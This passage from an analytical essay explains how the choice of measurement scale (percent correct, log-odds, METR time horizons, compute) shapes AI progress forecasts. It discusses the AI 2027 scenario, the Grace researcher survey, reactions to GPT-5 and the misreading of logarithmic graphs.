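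Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three figures that could help: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. None of them measures a model's skill. Outside evaluators like those Kaplan wants would check such figures at Anthropic, and this would partly answer the question of who verifies compliance.

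A shared limit would also change who has the advantage. If the leader stops at the limit and a rival is four months behind, the rival catches up in skill in roughly four months. Who does better then depends on chips, data, customers and cost. Companies and countries with the most computing power would therefore lose less from such an agreement than those whose main asset is a better model. A company that stops alone takes a greater risk, because its rivals can pass it if it pauses for longer than they are behind. OpenAI says that its own pause in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models, hurt its competitive position.

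### Matching scales to questions

| Scale | Strategic question it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | Does a model pass the mark needed for this kind of task? | How soon it will do the remaining tasks |
| Percentile among people | Which people does it outperform at this task? | How far it is beyond the best person |
| Elo rating | How often will it win this kind of contest on equal terms? | Who wins when one side has more resources |
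| Capabilities index | Which models are ahead overall? | What a lead of ten points lets someone do |
| Time horizon | How long are the tidy tasks it usually completes? | Whether it has the judgment for open-ended work |
| Prediction error | Is the next base model stronger than the last? | Which finished model is more capable |
| Training compute | Who has the resources to train a similar model? | How well they use them |
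| Capacity to run agents | How many copies can someone run at once? | Whether the copies can do the job |
| Cost per accepted result | Who can get more of this work done on a given budget? | Who will be first to do something new |
| Revenue | Who is winning customers? | Who has the strongest unreleased model |
| Lag in months | How recently was the leader where the follower is now? | What the leader can do before the follower catches up |

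## How the choice of scale has changed forecasts and public debate

Many AI forecasts extend a line through past results. A line that is straight on one scale usually bends on another, so part of the forecast depends on the choice of scale. The three models introduced at the beginning score 50%, 73% and 88%, and can handle tasks of one, four and sixteen hours. A forecaster who has seen only the first two, released a year apart, could extend a straight line in any of the units in the table below. The table again assumes that each additional unit of log-odds corresponds to tasks four times as long. It counts a month of work as 167 hours, following METR's (2026) note on the limits of time horizons.

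| Straight line in | Forecast score of third model | Forecast task length of third model | Years from first model to month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 96% | 82 hours | 2.1 |
| Log-odds, or logarithm of task length | 88% | 16 hours | 3.7 |
| Hours | 80% | 7 hours | 55 |

Every line passes exactly through both known results. The line in percent correct reaches 100% after 2.2 years and then gives impossible scores above 100%, while the line in log-odds approaches 100% without reaching it. Forecasters in practice have more than two results, which usually rules out the worst choices. But several curves can fit noisy data about equally well and then diverge quickly beyond it.

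Even people who agree on the scale can get different dates by counting hours differently. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, started from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours and projected that AI could do a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031. Those dates fit a doubling every seven months if a week has 168 hours. METR counts working hours, and with a 40-hour week the same doubling rate gives early 2027, spring 2028 and mid-2030. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon reached about a working week in 2026, because horizons were doubling faster than every seven months. From there, month-long tasks are about 7 months away at the latest rate and 14 months away at the seven-month doubling rate.

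### The gap between 2047 and 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers produced two very different dates for what seems to be the same event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

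Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the one for tasks. Yet it was more than sixty years later in the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people answered others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that would be hard to automate probably led them to give later dates.

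The forecasts also depended on how respondents had to express their uncertainty. Half gave the year in which they expected a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance for fixed years. For the question about tasks, even odds were 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, whereas 2116 was 93 years ahead. If someone gave a chance below 50% for the last fixed year, their 50% date therefore came from the curve. In the simplest gamma distribution, a 25% chance within 50 years implies a 50% chance within 120 years, and a 30% chance within 50 years implies a 50% chance within 97. A five-point difference, which few people could defend, therefore moves the date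 by more than two decades.

The survey also repeated Hanson's question about the fraction of the distance to human level. If progress is constant, the median answer implies that AI will reach human level in the respondent's own area in 19 years. The same survey therefore gives estimates of 19 years, 24 years (2047) and 93 years (2116). The wording probably explains most of the gap between 2047 and 2116, but the figure of 2116 also depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

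### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential growth

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It relied partly on METR's time horizons. The forecast gave substantial weight to the possibility that the horizon would not only keep doubling but take 10% less time over each doubling than over the last. If the first doubling takes d months and each one takes r times as long as the one before, then

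time for n doublings = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With ordinary exponential growth, r is 1 and the time is n × d. The table uses a starting horizon of one hour, a first doubling that takes four months, and a work year of 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Month of work | Year of work | Century of work | Unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as long as the last | 30 months | 44 months | 70 months | never |
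| 5% less time | 25 months | 34 months | 48 months | 80 months |
| 10% less time | 22 months | 27 months | 34 months | 40 months |

The three assumptions are hard to tell apart for the first year or two, but only the last two lead to an unlimited horizon on a fixed date. METR accepts that there is a good argument for such a curve eventually. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of task it could complete, and steady doubling never reaches an unlimited horizon. But it also notes that this one assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for fully automated programming anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to settle it.

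Critics attacked the assumption soon after publication. A blogger writing as titotal pointed out that the date of the unlimited horizon hardly depends on what AI can do today. In the formula, the time until that date is d / (1 − r), so an AI with a horizon of one second would reach it at the same time as one with a horizon of one hour. METR found that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity on a fixed date. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the horizon would have to reach about four hours by the end of that year to match the scenario's accelerating curve.

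Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, which may also partly explain the apparent speed-up in 2024. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons would have grown quickly even if their ability had improved at a constant pace. This can't explain the fast growth since then, from one hour to a working week.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their scenario required. They later revised this to about 75%. The first figure was an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75% from the start.

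In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons this way has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated programming, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how fast horizon growth will accelerate. The group therefore added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers.

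The second of these involves its own choice of scale, because it assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes programmers 1.2 times as fast one year and 1.4 times as fast the next, the extra speed has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. If it keeps doubling every year, programmers will be five times as fast 4.3 years after the first measurement. If the speed itself grows by a constant percentage instead, it will take 9.3 years, and if it rises by 0.2 a year, it will take 19. Subtracting one is reasonable, since a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, but it makes the forecast about five years shorter than constant percentage growth would.

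The group's latest dates rest mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI itself makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All the group's forecasters now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

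Their methods give dates for the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The latest comes from extrapolating programmers' own reports of their speed-up exponentially, and the earliest from keeping only the runs of the group's old model that match METR's estimate. The range is narrow for such different methods, but several of them depend on the same recent acceleration, so they could all be wrong together.

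Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are changing their views too quickly. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, and AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. These objections apply whichever scale is used, because they concern what caused the trend and how far it will spread.

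### Forecasts of test scores and contests

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most were too low, contrary to the common claim that AI is overhyped. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen. Todd's own projections, which were meant to continue existing trends, were also too slow.

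Redoing a forecast from the same data on another scale can show whether the scale caused such an error. In the earlier example of ten-digit arithmetic, the three models scored 0.1%, 11% and 60%. A straight line through the first two scores predicts only 21% for the third model. A straight line in the log-odds of getting a single digit right predicts 55%, which is close to the actual score, so the first forecast failed because of its scale. Hanson's forecast, which assumed a constant rate, went wrong in a similar way.

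Many real forecasting failures don't pass this test. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. The gain was 7.5 times what they expected in percentage points and about four times in log-odds. Changing the scale makes the error look smaller, but MATH was so new that there was hardly any trend to extend on either scale.

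In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Medals can hide progress because they don't show how close a system came to the threshold. Google DeepMind's system missed gold by one point in 2024, so anyone following the points could have seen that gold was close. The forecasters had no such scores to follow in 2022, so their error came from expecting mathematical ability to improve more slowly than it did.

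Cotra's forecast shows that using the right scale doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In January 2026 Cotra expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By November it was about a working week, at the top of that range. Cotra had assumed exponential growth but mostly used the long-run doubling time. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon in November 2025, doubling every seven months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 60.

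Other forecasts missed because of bad data. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, and the best model got about 75%. Commenters at the time counted this against the scenario. But some of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, so the highest score a model could legitimately get may have been just under 85%.

### Was GPT-5 a wall?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, less than four months after o3. Many commentators were disappointed, and a New Yorker headline asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Others thought the model was in line with the existing trend, and the scores were consistent with several interpretations.

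| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 | Change | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% | 74.9% | 5.8 points | none |
| 50% time horizon, as first reported | 92 minutes | 137 minutes | 49% | 6.5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 25% | 11.5 months |

The 50% horizon was growing slightly faster than its trend of doubling every seven months, even though a gain of 5.8 points on a famous test looks like the end of rapid progress. The 80% horizon was growing much more slowly. Each doubling time is based on only two models with wide margins of error, so these estimates are not strong evidence.

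"AI has slowed down" can be true in one row and false in another. "AI has hit a wall" is a stronger claim, because it means that improvement has stopped. A gain on one scale is still a gain on any other scale that preserves order, and GPT-5 was better than o3 in every row, so the claim that AI had hit a wall was wrong.

People's reactions depended as much on their expectations as on the scale. ryan_greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August was possible, and read the same results as progress somewhat faster than the historical rate but without a very large jump. A supporter of AI 2027's accelerating curve had to count them as a missed forecast. The name GPT-5 probably made the disappointment worse, because it led people to compare the release with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so much of the improvement was already familiar.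 GPT-5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's, which is about five doublings in 29 months.

### How METR's graph came to stand for all of AI

After GPT-5, people who wanted to show that AI had not stalled increasingly pointed to METR's graph. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers who have time for only one indicator to choose this graph. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph".

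Much of the debate began with METR's original paper in March 2025, which predicted that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within about five years. According to *interpreting the metr time horizons post*, many readers took this to mean that AI would be ready to automate much of the economy by then. *The latest AI scaling graph* blames social media posts for extending the result to tasks in general, which the paper did not do. In Transformer, Witkin holds METR partly responsible because its announcement described the measure as the length of tasks AI agents can complete.

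METR's own warnings show how much it can matter to extend the software trend to other kinds of work. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If they also double every seven months, they will reach any given length three to four years later than software horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Applying the software trend to such work misreads what the graph covers, and redrawing the graph on another scale would not fix that.

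Witkin's main objections concern the data. METR had only about three successful human attempts per task, and it paid people by the hour, which may have encouraged them to work slowly despite bonuses for speed. By Witkin's count, up to two thirds of the longer software tasks may have appeared in some form in the models' training data. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range where most of 2025's progress occurred.

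If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but Witkin argues that the error probably grows with task length, because experts save more time on long tasks than on short ones. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. If the longest really take experts a fifth of the recorded time and the shortest times are accurate, a doubling time of seven months would become about eight and a half. The long-run trend would remain, but the same error concentrated in the range from one to four hours could create or hide an acceleration within a single year. METR makes a similar concession about 2025, since most of its longer tasks have estimated times.

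Errors that come from motive are harder to identify. Companies that sell AI benefit when people expect fast progress. Choosing which results to publish, as Meta could with its private versions on Arena, is better evidence of motive than choosing a scale. But company leaders' forecasts were among the most accurate in Todd's comparison. Their incentives may have biased them in the direction that happened to be right.

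### Reading logarithmic graphs

METR's graph also looks different depending on its vertical axis. On a linear axis, the latest doubling always fills half the height, so steady exponential growth seems to have taken off recently no matter when the graph is drawn. On a logarithmic axis, the same growth is a straight line, and a real acceleration appears as a bend. The explainer for policymakers notes that the change of pace in 2024 is easier to see on a logarithmic axis.

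Experiments suggest that many people misread both kinds of graph. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing pollution index and asked them to predict its later values by intuition. Participants greatly underestimated those values, whether they saw numbers or a graph.

In 2020 Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to see the same COVID-19 death counts on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Of those who saw the linear graph, 84% correctly identified which of two periods had the larger increase in deaths, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. People who saw the logarithmic graph also made less accurate predictions and had different policy preferences. Semra Sevi and colleagues found in a Canadian experiment the same year that the choice of axis made no difference to support for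 confinement.

The American question was about the number of deaths added, which a linear graph shows directly. A question about whether the growth rate had changed would have favoured the logarithmic graph, at least among people who know how to read one. METR's graph could also affect readers differently, because an extra hour of time horizon is harder to grasp intuitively than an extra death.
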